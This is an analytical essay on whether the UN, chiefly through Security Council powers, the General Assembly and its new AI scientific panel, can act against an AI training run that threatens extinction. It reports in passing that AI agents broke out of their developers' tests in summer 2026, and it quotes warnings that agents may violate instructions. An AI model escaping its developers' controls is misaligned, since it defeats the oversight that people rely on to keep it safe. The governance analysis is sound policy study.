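Economists had mostly written about national public goods until 1999, when Inge Kaul and two colleagues edited *Global Public Goods* for the UN Development Programme. Kaul (2005) later gave the standard definition of a pure public good, but some of the literature that followed the book used the term more broadly. *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods* also counts goods that anyone may use in practice, such as free schooling, even though a school could turn pupils away. An essay in the Global Policy Forum's archive calls equity itself a global public good. These broader uses may help win support for development policy, but a legal power based on such a broad term would have no clear limits.

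Nick Bostrom applied the idea of a global public good to existential risk in a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He argued that this good is unusually hard to supply because most of its beneficiaries have not been born. Even a world government would capture only a small part of the benefit if it counted only people alive today. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), an Oxford report on diplomacy and governance, likewise described two kinds of free-riding, by countries on each other and by the present generation on later ones. The second kind affects the UN too, because its members are governments that answer to living people.

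In *Our Common Agenda*, his report on the UN's future, Guterres described peace as one of the main global public goods that states had founded the UN to deliver (United Nations, 2021). He added that when the world fails to provide such goods, it gets "global public 'bads'", some of them existential. This is the closest a major UN report has come to arguing that preventing extinction is a public good and therefore a job for the UN.

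But Guterres did not claim that the label gave the UN any authority. He acknowledged that "global public goods" had no agreed definition and left member states to decide which goods needed new commitments. He wrote that better governance of these goods "does not require new institutions". He also proposed an Emergency Platform to bring governments, companies and experts together in a global crisis, but it would not be a permanent body.

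Three years later, more than 40 UN bodies contributed to a white paper on AI governance. In it, the United Nations (2024) drew lessons about transparency and accountability from the rules that govern global public goods, but turned to international law, including the Charter and human rights, for the legal basis of AI governance.

### Whether a public good gives the UN any power

The SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 shows why the UN needs more than an economic argument. Prompt reporting of a new disease benefits every country, but Barrett points out that China had no legal obligation to report SARS, because the WHO's regulations then required reports of only plague, cholera and yellow fever. China concealed the outbreak, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. States created a duty to report such outbreaks only when they revised the regulations in 2005.

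A large benefit also does not give the UN a new power, because its implied powers follow from the tasks that states gave it. Barrett notes that the UN cannot tax and that states join treaties voluntarily. He does not think the world would necessarily be better off without sovereignty, because peoples want different things and a world government would have to favour some over others. Bostrom argued in 2002 that respect for sovereignty does not excuse inaction against a major existential risk. Many people would accept that as a moral claim, but the Charter contains no exception to sovereignty for existential risk.

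*The Decay of Consent* (Krisch 2014) examined whether global problems had weakened the requirement of state consent in competition law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. It found that international law still depended largely on consent, but that states increasingly bypassed it through informal arrangements and unilateral action. If governments cannot agree on AI at the UN, a few powerful ones may therefore set the rules by themselves.

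Advocates can make a better legal argument from the Charter's provisions on cooperation. Articles 1(3) and 1(4) make cooperation among states a purpose of the UN, and in Article 56 members pledge to act jointly and separately in cooperation with the organization.

Public goods theory adds a reason to think that separate action will not be enough, since one careless developer can endanger everyone. A member that refused even to discuss joint action would then struggle to reconcile its refusal with its pledge.

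The articles name no institution and no measure, which weakens this argument. Article 1(4) calls the UN "a centre", which does not rule out others. A government could say it already cooperates through a small group of allies or a treaty outside the UN. The ICJ's climate opinion leaves states a similar choice over how to cooperate, and it concerns the environment rather than AI. The articles also do not say whether states should ban dangerous training runs, license them or pay for safety research. Choosing between these on economic grounds requires estimates of the costs and benefits, which the company and the scientists dispute. As Barrett notes, supplying a public good that costs more than it is worth makes the world worse off.

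To protect the ozone layer, states had to agree on specific rules and funding. The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries outside the treaty, and amendments in 1990 provided money to help developing countries comply. The UN's environment programme helped governments negotiate the protocol, but their obligations come from the treaty itself.

The UN may also not be the best place to start. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading AI models, and Barrett argues that public goods are generally easier to supply when fewer countries share them. With only two countries, each can credibly threaten to stop cooperating if the other does. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might therefore remove more of the risk, and sooner, than a negotiation among 193 states.

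Advocates of a UN role can reply that the other 191 members would bear the danger without a say in how much to accept, and that more countries may be able to train dangerous systems as the cost falls. These are strong reasons to involve the UN, but the first rests on fairness and the second on the need for a lasting agreement. The public goods argument alone would support any arrangement that prevented extinction, with or without the UN.

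### Access to AI as a competing public good

Many governments want more access to AI, and they can use the same economic argument for this. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, lists the broadest possible access to AI among the aims of global governance, alongside preparing for existential risks. The UN's white paper calls for investment in computing power, access to data and "democratizing AI". According to the Inquirer opinion column *AI's greatest risk*, China describes AI safety as a global public good. But at a summit in South Korea in November 2025, President Xi Jinping also spoke of making AI itself a public good for the international community.

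Some forms of access fit the economic definition of a public good well. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them without leaving less for others, and the developer can no longer stop people from using them. Computing power is different, because a chip that one person is using is unavailable to others. States could still open it to everyone, as they have with schooling.

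If being a public good were enough to make something the UN's responsibility, the UN would therefore have to spread AI as well as restrain it. If wider access added five more developers to the five in the example, each with the same 2% risk, the total risk would rise from 9.6% to 18.3%. Publishing a dangerous model would be especially hard to undo, because nobody could recall all the copies.

Advocates can answer that using AI is different from training the most capable systems. A farmer in Kenya who wants advice about crops needs a reliable model, not the means to build a more powerful one. The UN could promote access to such models while supporting limits on dangerous training. States made a similar bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promises help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that give up nuclear weapons. The distinction would be harder to enforce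 with AI, because someone who downloads a capable model for crop advice can retrain it for other purposes.

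## What the Security Council could order

The General Assembly could ask the company's government to stop the training and other governments to stop selling the company chips. The Security Council could order both, and the company's government could not object to an enforcement measure on the ground that the matter is domestic. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such an order, and two of them are home to almost all the leading AI developers.

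### How a decision comes to bind every member

Under Article 39 of the Charter, the Council determines whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". Such a finding lets it use the enforcement powers in Chapter VII. The training-run case involves no attack, so the Council would have to find a threat to the peace.

| Article | What the Council may do | In the training-run case |
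|---|---|---|
| 40 | Call on the parties to take provisional measures that do not prejudge their rights | Call on the government to suspend the training while independent scientists examine the system |
| 41 | Order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade and communications | Order a halt, and order every other state to stop selling the company chips and to freeze its assets |
| 42 | Take military action if measures under Article 41 are, or would be, inadequate | Authorise states to disable the data centre by force |

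Under Article 25, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a state must comply even if it has no seat on the Council and opposed the measure. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the ICJ said that a resolution's language and background must be examined to tell whether the Council meant it to be binding. Diplomats therefore argue for days over whether the Council "decides" that states shall do something or merely "urges" them to.

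Article 103 gives members' obligations under the Charter priority over their other treaties. In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya argued that a 1971 convention on aircraft sabotage let it try them at home. The ICJ refused to protect Libya from the order while the case continued, because it provisionally found that the Council's decision prevailed over the convention. Likewise, if the Council ordered an embargo on chips, a country would have to stop exporting them even if it had promised in a trade agreement to export them freely.

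Under Article 27, a substantive decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda, need nine votes from any members. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII, so a permanent member may veto measures against itself.

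### Whether a training run can threaten the peace

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Council has long read the phrase to cover more than a danger of war. In January 1992 its members declared at a summit that economic, social, humanitarian and ecological instability could also threaten peace and security. The government would argue for the narrower meaning, and say that a company running a lawful business at home does not endanger anyone's peace.

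In Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council declared any act of international terrorism a threat to the peace. It ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and to freeze terrorists' money. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council made the same finding about the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and ordered states to keep them from private actors. Resolution 1540 is the better precedent for AI because it names no country or attack and addresses what private actors might one day do with weapons they did not yet have.

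The Council can also find a threat to international peace and security where there is no hostile intent. In Resolution 2177 of September 2014, it unanimously determined that "the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was such a threat. But by then Ebola had killed more than 2,000 people in West Africa, and the governments of the affected countries wanted help. The resolution called on states to lift travel bans and send medical staff, but did not order them to.

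The attempt to extend this practice to climate change failed. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate-related security risks a regular part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. The draft had 113 co-sponsoring states and imposed no sanctions. Twelve Council members voted for it, China abstained, and India and Russia voted against it. Russia's vote was a veto. Its ambassador complained that the text turned a scientific and economic issue into a political one, and the same objection could be made to a resolution on AI. The veto shows that a mild resolution can fail even with a large majority behind it. It does not prove that the Council lacked the power to adopt the resolution, since a permanent member may block a lawful resolution for any reason.

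In 1995 the appeals chamber of the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered how far the Council may stretch the phrase "threat to the peace". The Council had created the tribunal under Chapter VII, and Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb on trial there, argued that it had no power to do so. The chamber rejected his argument. It held that the Council has very wide discretion under Article 39, and that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples, so the Council could create a court even though the article doesn't mention one. But it added that the Council is still bound by law. Although a threat to the peace is largely a political concept, a finding that one exists must at least stay within the purposes and principles of the Charter.

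A finding that the training run threatens the peace would stay within those limits. Qualified scientists would have warned the Council that the run could kill everyone in all 193 member states. The Council could also rely on the more traditional danger of an armed attack, since a government that believed a foreign data centre might kill its whole population would have a motive to bomb it. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared Iraq would use it to build nuclear weapons, and the Council unanimously condemned the attack. The risk of a similar strike would let the Council find a threat to the peace without first deciding whether the scientists or the company are right.

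However, no precedent obliges the Council to make the finding. Under Article 39, the Council "shall determine" whether a threat exists, but the judgement is its own, and no court can order it to reach one. The ICJ has said it has no general power to review the decisions of other UN organs. The *Tadić* judges could examine the Council's powers only because their tribunal's jurisdiction depended on those powers.

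*The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists the link between AI and Article 39 among five gaps in the Council's work and calls it underdeveloped. The study is mainly about AI in armed conflict. The Council would have even less of its own practice to follow for an accident in a civilian laboratory, where there are no opposing sides or battlefield.

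### A resolution on the model of 1540

In September 2026, Bengio asked the Council for a licensing system for the most capable AI (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Resolution 1540 is the obvious model. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid private actors from making or acquiring weapons of mass destruction. States must also account for dangerous materials, guard them and control their export. A committee of the Council collects reports on what each state has done to comply.

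Suppose the Council's members draft a resolution requiring every state to license large training runs. They might define "large" as more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

| Clause | Closest precedent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed training of systems that could escape human control threatens the peace | The finding in 1540 on the spread of weapons | Fairly well, though states agreed that those weapons kill |
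| Every state must make unlicensed large training runs a crime | 1373 on financing terrorism; 1540 on private actors | Well |
| Every state must secure advanced chips and model weights and control their export | 1540 on materials related to weapons | Well |
| Every state must report to a committee of the Council | 1373 and 1540 | Very well |
| A state may grant a licence only if independent tests meet a common safety standard | None | The Council has never set a technical standard for a lawful civilian industry worldwide |
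| Inspectors may enter any large data centre in any country | The Iraq inspections from 1991 | Poorly, since they concerned one state that had lost a war |
| The government must suspend the company's training run | The orders to Iran in 2006 to stop enriching uranium | Better than one would expect |

Iran said that it was enriching uranium for power stations, other governments suspected a weapons programme, and nobody had proved either claim. In July 2006 the Council demanded under Article 40 that Iran suspend enrichment, including research and development. That December it made the suspension an order under Article 41 and added sanctions, but Iran kept enriching. So the Council has already ordered a government to halt a technical programme that the government called peaceful, because of a disputed future danger. It did so without expressly finding a threat to the peace. But Iran had broken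 its reporting duties under an inspection agreement, whereas the company's government has broken no treaty on AI.

Resolution 1540 targets different actors from the draft. It defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", and the Council had in mind terrorists and smugglers such as the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. An AI company with a government licence acts under lawful authority. The comparison still partly holds, because 1540 also makes states supervise chemical plants, laboratories and other lawful businesses that handle dangerous materials. But it is a precedent only for making businesses guard what they have.

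The clauses with good precedents would not stop the training run. Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt "appropriate effective" laws but lets each state decide what those are. A licensing resolution modelled on it would leave the decision to the company's own government, which does not believe the scientists and would presumably grant the licence. To stop the run, the Council would have to add the common safety standard or order the suspension directly, and a permanent member would oppose those clauses most strongly.

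The Resolution 1540 model has also had mixed results. More than 180 states have sent the 1540 committee at least one report, which is impressive because most of them had no part in writing the duty to do so. But a report that a law exists does not show that anybody enforces it, and the committee has no inspectors. An equivalent body for AI would rely mostly on what governments chose to tell it.

Resolution 1540 may already cover one route to catastrophe, the use of AI to make a biological weapon. It requires every state to have laws against making such weapons and against helping someone make them, whether or not AI is used. Without creating any new obligation, the Council could ask its 1540 committee to examine how AI changes the danger.

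### The objection that the Council is not a legislature

When the Council debated the draft of Resolution 1540 in April 2004, several governments objected to imposing its duties through a Council resolution. India, which was not on the Council, warned against letting the Council make law for every state. Pakistan, a Council member, thought such duties should be created by treaty, but it voted for the resolution.

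Their objection has a basis in the structure of the Charter. States gave the Council emergency powers to deal with particular, temporary crises. A duty to license every large training run in every country, with no end date, would be a general law. States normally make such laws by treaty, which each state is free not to join. For this reason, Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that the Council had exceeded its powers in Resolution 1373. Even the *Tadić* judges, who took a broad view of the Council's powers, remarked that the UN system has "no legislature, in the technical sense of the term".

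The unfairness is a more serious problem than the formal defect. Fifteen governments would write rules for 193, and five of them could veto any rule that would hurt them. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to Resolution 1540 on the same grounds, because the permanent members were tightening controls on everyone else while keeping their own arsenals. A licensing resolution might likewise benefit the two AI powers by making it harder for a company in India or Brazil to catch up.

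Advocates can reply that Article 39 refers to "any" threat and does not limit the Council to threats from one country. If thousands of people in dozens of countries could each cause the same disaster, an order to one government would achieve little. Stefan Talmon defended the two resolutions along these lines in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), but held that such general duties must be necessary for peace and proportionate to the threat. States have also largely accepted both resolutions, passing the laws, submitting the reports, and letting the Council renew the 1540 committee, whose mandate runs to 2032.

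The reply shows that the Council may sometimes legislate, but it is less convincing for AI, because Resolutions 1373 and 1540 both built on existing treaties. Much of 1373 came from a convention on terrorist financing that the General Assembly had adopted in 1999. Only four states had ratified it by September 2001, but every state had had a chance to negotiate it. Resolution 1540 drew on three widely accepted treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. There is no treaty on training AI systems from which the Council could copy a definition, a threshold or a safety standard, so it would be writing the law from nothing, which is what India and Pakistan feared.

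The absence of a treaty is a good argument for a temporary order from the Council. If the training starts in three weeks, no treaty will be ready, and a suspension of a few months would keep the question open while states negotiate. A time limit would also remove most of the objection, because everyone agrees that Chapter VII is for temporary measures against particular dangers.

### What states have said about AI in the Council

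The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. China's representative said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the US representative warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to chair it.

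The members have never agreed on what the Council's role should be. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, reports that some members wanted the Council to anticipate technological threats, while others preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia in particular worried about pre-empting negotiations elsewhere. In October 2024 the members did agree on a presidential statement committing the Council to consider scientific advances more systematically. Such a statement needs the consent of all fifteen members but creates no duties for other states, and this one was about science in general.

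The American position had hardened by the open debate of 24 September 2025, after a change of president. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, the US representative said, and he called fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. Poland's president wanted the Council to take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. Both statements are in the UN press release on the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. That December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece promised in a joint statement to keep following AI's implications for the Council's mandate. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, took the statement's careful wording as a sign that states were divided over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

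France convened the most important meeting so far, a ministerial briefing on 23 September 2026. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. That summer, AI agents had broken out of their developers' tests. Bengio told the members that the dangers were "real and imminent". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke after him.

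None of the requests from speakers outside government would need Chapter VII. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and a fast system for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full records of what their AI agents do, and warned against letting frightening stories drive decisions.

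To justify the Council's involvement, France argued that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The argument is shrewd because it links AI to the weapons that the Council already dealt with in Resolution 1540. It covers a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, but it does not obviously cover a training run, where the scientists fear the system itself. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, came closer to addressing that fear when he compared AI to the atom and said that the international community must now regulate it. Liberia's ambassador offered a broader test, under which any technology that affects warfare, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview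 of the Council".

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the American answer. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could ...*, quote him as saying that worries about control are no reason to pause AI's development or to constrain it with a new global governance structure. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios was objecting to the policy, and in these remarks he did not deny that the Council has the legal power. His government does not need to deny it, because it can veto a Council resolution.

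China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite line. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he warned major powers against using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and said that AI should remain a shared asset for humanity. China also wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight. This is probably weaker support for a licensing resolution than it sounds, because Fu gave development the same weight as security, and regulation by a company's own government is very different from an order by the Council.

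Russia was closer to the United States on the main point. Its deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the members that the companies were right to say they could not prevent disaster alone. He wanted a single set of global standards but planned to pursue them through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain was about to chair.

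The Council adopted no resolution or statement afterward, and no speaker appears to have asked it to find a threat to the peace. Of the five permanent members, two wanted common rules, two rejected or resisted international control, and China wanted cooperation but did not say that the Council should impose it.

The Council discussed technology again on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on resolving conflicts. Six days earlier, a new informal group of experts on technology, peace and security had met for the first time, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The Council has had no regular source of technical advice on AI. The group may help with that, but as an informal body it cannot adopt measures.

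Guterres told the debate that the Council had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also called for common baselines for the most capable systems and a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. The duty is easier to defend politically than legally. Article 24 of the Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility" for peace but does not specify what the Council must do about any particular danger, and a member does not break the Charter by voting against a resolution on AI.

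The Center on International Cooperation thinks that debates like these contribute to customary law, because states repeat ideas such as meaningful human control until they become hard to reject. This may be true of weapons, where many governments use nearly the same words. But the two states whose practice matters most have told the Council different things about civilian training runs, and one has explicitly rejected international control, which makes it hard for a custom to form.

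### Raising the alarm and acting after a veto

If no member wants to bring the training run to the Council, the Secretary-General can. Article 99 allows him to raise "any matter which in his opinion may threaten" international peace and security. This low threshold suits a disputed risk because he does not have to show that the threat exists. The Council's rules then require its president to call a meeting.

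Secretaries-General have rarely invoked Article 99. Dag Hammarskjöld invoked it over the Congo in 1960, and within a day the Council had authorised a UN force. Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023. Two days later thirteen members voted for a ceasefire, the United Kingdom abstained, and the United States vetoed the resolution. Invoking the article secures a hearing and some publicity, but the members decide what happens next. Since its wording is "may", a Secretary-General who kept quiet about the training run would not be breaching it. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, when the choice passes to his successor.

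A hearing could still be worthwhile in the training-run case because the government would have to explain publicly to other governments why it thought the scientists were wrong. If it had never examined the warning, other governments would see that, which would be embarrassing.

After a veto, the General Assembly can take up the matter under *Uniting for Peace*, a resolution it adopted in 1950, during the Korean War. The resolution applies when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Nine Council members or a majority of all UN members can then call an emergency special session, which must meet within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

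The Assembly used the procedure in 1956, after Britain and France vetoed resolutions on 30 October calling on Israel to withdraw from Egypt. The next day Britain and France began their own attack on Egypt. The Assembly's emergency session created a UN force, which was sent there. The Assembly used the procedure again in 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February. Within a week of the invasion, 141 members had voted to demand that Russia withdraw and five had voted against. Russia did not withdraw, because the Assembly can only recommend.

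In *Uniting for Peace*, the Assembly also claimed the right to recommend armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The training run could at most be called a threat to the peace, for which the Assembly may recommend only milder measures. Since 2022, a standing rule has required the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. A government that vetoed an order to halt the training would have to expect that debate, but could let the training continue during it.

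A recommendation to stop selling chips to the company could have more effect than the vote on Ukraine, because only the handful of countries that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them would need to act. But Taiwan, which makes a large share of the most advanced chips, is not a UN member and might not follow the recommendation. The recommendation would also come too late to stop a company that is about to start its largest training run, because the company would already have the chips.

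## What the UN does about AI now and which states support it

The General Assembly has made general recommendations about AI but has never asked a government to stop a particular training run. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel to study AI and an annual conference where governments and others discuss it. Neither can inspect a company or set a binding rule. The states that wanted these bodies disagree about their purpose, and the disagreement became public in November 2026, when the Assembly's members voted on a Russian text about the UN's role.

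### How the Assembly came to create two AI bodies

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States proposed it, and it passed without a vote. One paragraph calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights". In the training-run case, a worried state could quote this paragraph to the company's government, which let the resolution pass. But that government would reply that a system in training is not yet in use, and the Assembly did not say when a risk becomes undue.

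China proposed a second resolution, on helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. The Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, again without a vote.

Guterres had meanwhile appointed a group of experts, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, to consider what institutions the world needed. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that many UN bodies dealt with some aspect of AI but none had a mandate wide enough to cover the whole subject.

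In their summary, the advisers mentioned extinction only as a fear that some people had raised in consultations. They wrote that they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks. But they also wrote elsewhere that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution. Being unable to predict how AI will develop is a poor reason to set the worst outcomes aside.

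Researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and their colleagues had warned the advisers about this five months earlier, when only an interim report was out. Saad (2024), in *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, complained that the interim report mentioned existential risk so briefly and with so many qualifications that readers might doubt whether to take it seriously. The group wanted the advisers to add the precautionary principle to their guiding principles, in wording borrowed from the Rio Declaration. It also suggested that governments rehearse AI crises together and commit in advance to responses, such as a coordinated pause in development, if AI passed certain thresholds of capability or computing power.

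The advisers did not follow most of this advice. Their final report still attributed the concern about extinction to others, and it did not add precaution to its five guiding principles. In fairness, the evidence for loss of control was much weaker in 2024 than two years later, and the advisers needed a text that most members of a very diverse group could accept.

They also did not propose an international AI agency, because large international institutions are difficult to build and it was uncertain how serious the risks would become. If the risks became "more acute", they wrote, "such calculations may change", and AI might then need bodies that could verify compliance, enforce rules and respond to emergencies. But they set no test for when the risks would be acute enough. Someone could reasonably argue that they were by the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their developers' tests,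 but no UN body is responsible for deciding this.

Governments took up part of the report the same month. On 22 September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, as an annex to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, which is not legally binding, states agreed to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, and left the details for later negotiation.

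### What the panel and the Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In several respects, the Assembly created less than the advisers had proposed.

| | What the advisers proposed in 2024 | What the Assembly created in 2025 |
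|---|---|---|
| The panel's regular work | An annual report, plus quarterly digests on AI and development | One annual summary report |
| New risks | Ad hoc reports, particularly on new risks and gaps in governance | Thematic briefs, if the panel thinks them necessary |
| The conference | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | States would share them voluntarily | No mention |
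| Staff and money | A new AI office in the UN Secretariat | Existing UN staff and budgets, plus voluntary donations |

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose any conflicts of interest. Members may work for companies but not for the UN.

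The panel's task is to issue assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". This is a major limit in the training-run case, because the company's new system does not exist yet and the best evidence about its predecessors may be in files the company has never published. The panel could summarise outside scientists' work on such systems and informally consult experts, including the company's own if they were willing. It has no right to see the files, and its mandate does not provide for it to test systems.

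The AI panel's reports must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which is nearly the same formula that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses for its own work. But governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's reports line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings afterwards. Resolution 79/325 requires no such approval for the AI panel, so the panel can work much faster, and it reported on the summer's incident by September. However, a government that dislikes a finding can also disown it more easily.

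The Dialogue is a platform for governments, companies and others to discuss cooperation and share lessons. Its stated aim is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The resolution lists seven groups of topics, starting with safe, secure and trustworthy AI and ending with open-source software and open AI models. The list includes "robust human oversight" but not loss of control. Each year's two chairs write a summary, which nobody has to adopt.

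The one opportunity for a firmer outcome comes in 2027, when the chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. Such an agreement would still fall far short of agreed rules. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue in their present form.

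During the negotiations, another Oxford group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed four permanent working groups for the panel in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). One would have assessed loss of control and suggested thresholds for measuring danger. The final text lets the panel set up working groups "as needed" and names none. The panel chose to study loss of control, but a later panel could drop the subject without breaching its mandate.

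### The exclusion of military AI

The restriction to non-military AI tightened during the negotiations. In June 2025, a UN General Assembly draft mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Global Digital Compact. By July, the text limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue to that domain, and the final resolution kept the change.

The company's government could exploit this by declaring the new system a defence project and arguing that the panel and the Dialogue had to leave it alone, even though the danger to everyone else would be the same. The argument would be weaker for commercial models that armies also use, which include most of the leading models, because the panel could study their civilian uses.

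The Assembly discusses military AI separately, and its resolutions on that subject are also only recommendations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for one such resolution in 2024 but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a similar one in 2025. American diplomats said the 2025 resolution risked leading to a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology".

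The UN's arrangements do not cover a powerful AI system that a defence ministry trains in secret. The scientific panel is not allowed to study military projects, and the debates on military AI mostly concern weapons and battlefield decisions rather than whether a system might escape its makers' control.

### What the panel told governments in July 2026

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members, who wrote it in about a month and a half. The report's central warning is that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw also quotes it as saying, "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions."

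Bengio went slightly further in the press release from the United Nations (2026). He said there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", whether it acts alone or people misuse it. This is a claim about missing assurance, and the panel has not said that AI will probably kill everyone. But everyone is exposed to the risk, and most people would want a guarantee before accepting it.

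The panel also described what it called an evidence challenge, in which governments need evidence before they regulate but may miss their chance if they wait until it is conclusive. The panel's own timetable has the same problem. According to a United Nations transcript of the launch briefing, Ressa said the report's figures ran only to May, which already felt like a while ago. The best score on one test of 2,500 very hard questions had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The first full report is due in 2027.

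Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forty scientists from 37 countries had to agree on the text, and she said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the report is a fairly conservative statement of the danger. It gives no probability of extinction, but the group would have struggled to agree on a number, so we can infer little from the omission about what individual members believe.

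Journalists pressed the chairs on why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would politicise its science. Ressa said that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. They have a good point, because the US and Chinese governments, two of the most important for AI, distrust each other and would each look for signs that the panel had taken sides.

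The report may still have more legal effect than its form suggests. At the launch, Guterres told reporters that the assessment was going to every government that morning and said, "We can no longer say we did not know." The Human Rights Committee interprets the right to life as requiring states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats. After July 2026, a government would find it hard to argue in good faith that nobody could have foreseen the danger of losing control of an advanced AI system. However, the report would not prove that a particular training run was dangerous, because the panel did not assess any.

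### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel presented its report there. The meeting did not produce prescriptions, although Ressa had said at the launch the week before that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". IISD (2026) reports that participants emphasised science-based collaboration to deal with trust, equity and access, but it mentions no agreed rules. The mandate provided for nothing firmer than the chairs' summary.

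The AI panel may report facts but not prescribe policy. This separation between scientists who find facts and governments that act on them makes sense if the governments have a way to act. The IPCC reports to governments that can act by negotiating under a climate treaty, whereas the AI panel reports to the Dialogue, a two-day conference that can only hold discussions.

The most specific proposals came from Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. On safety, he asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He also asked for red lines, but these concerned dignity, discrimination and human decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. Two months later, Türk requested guarantees on safety and security that went well beyond these red lines.

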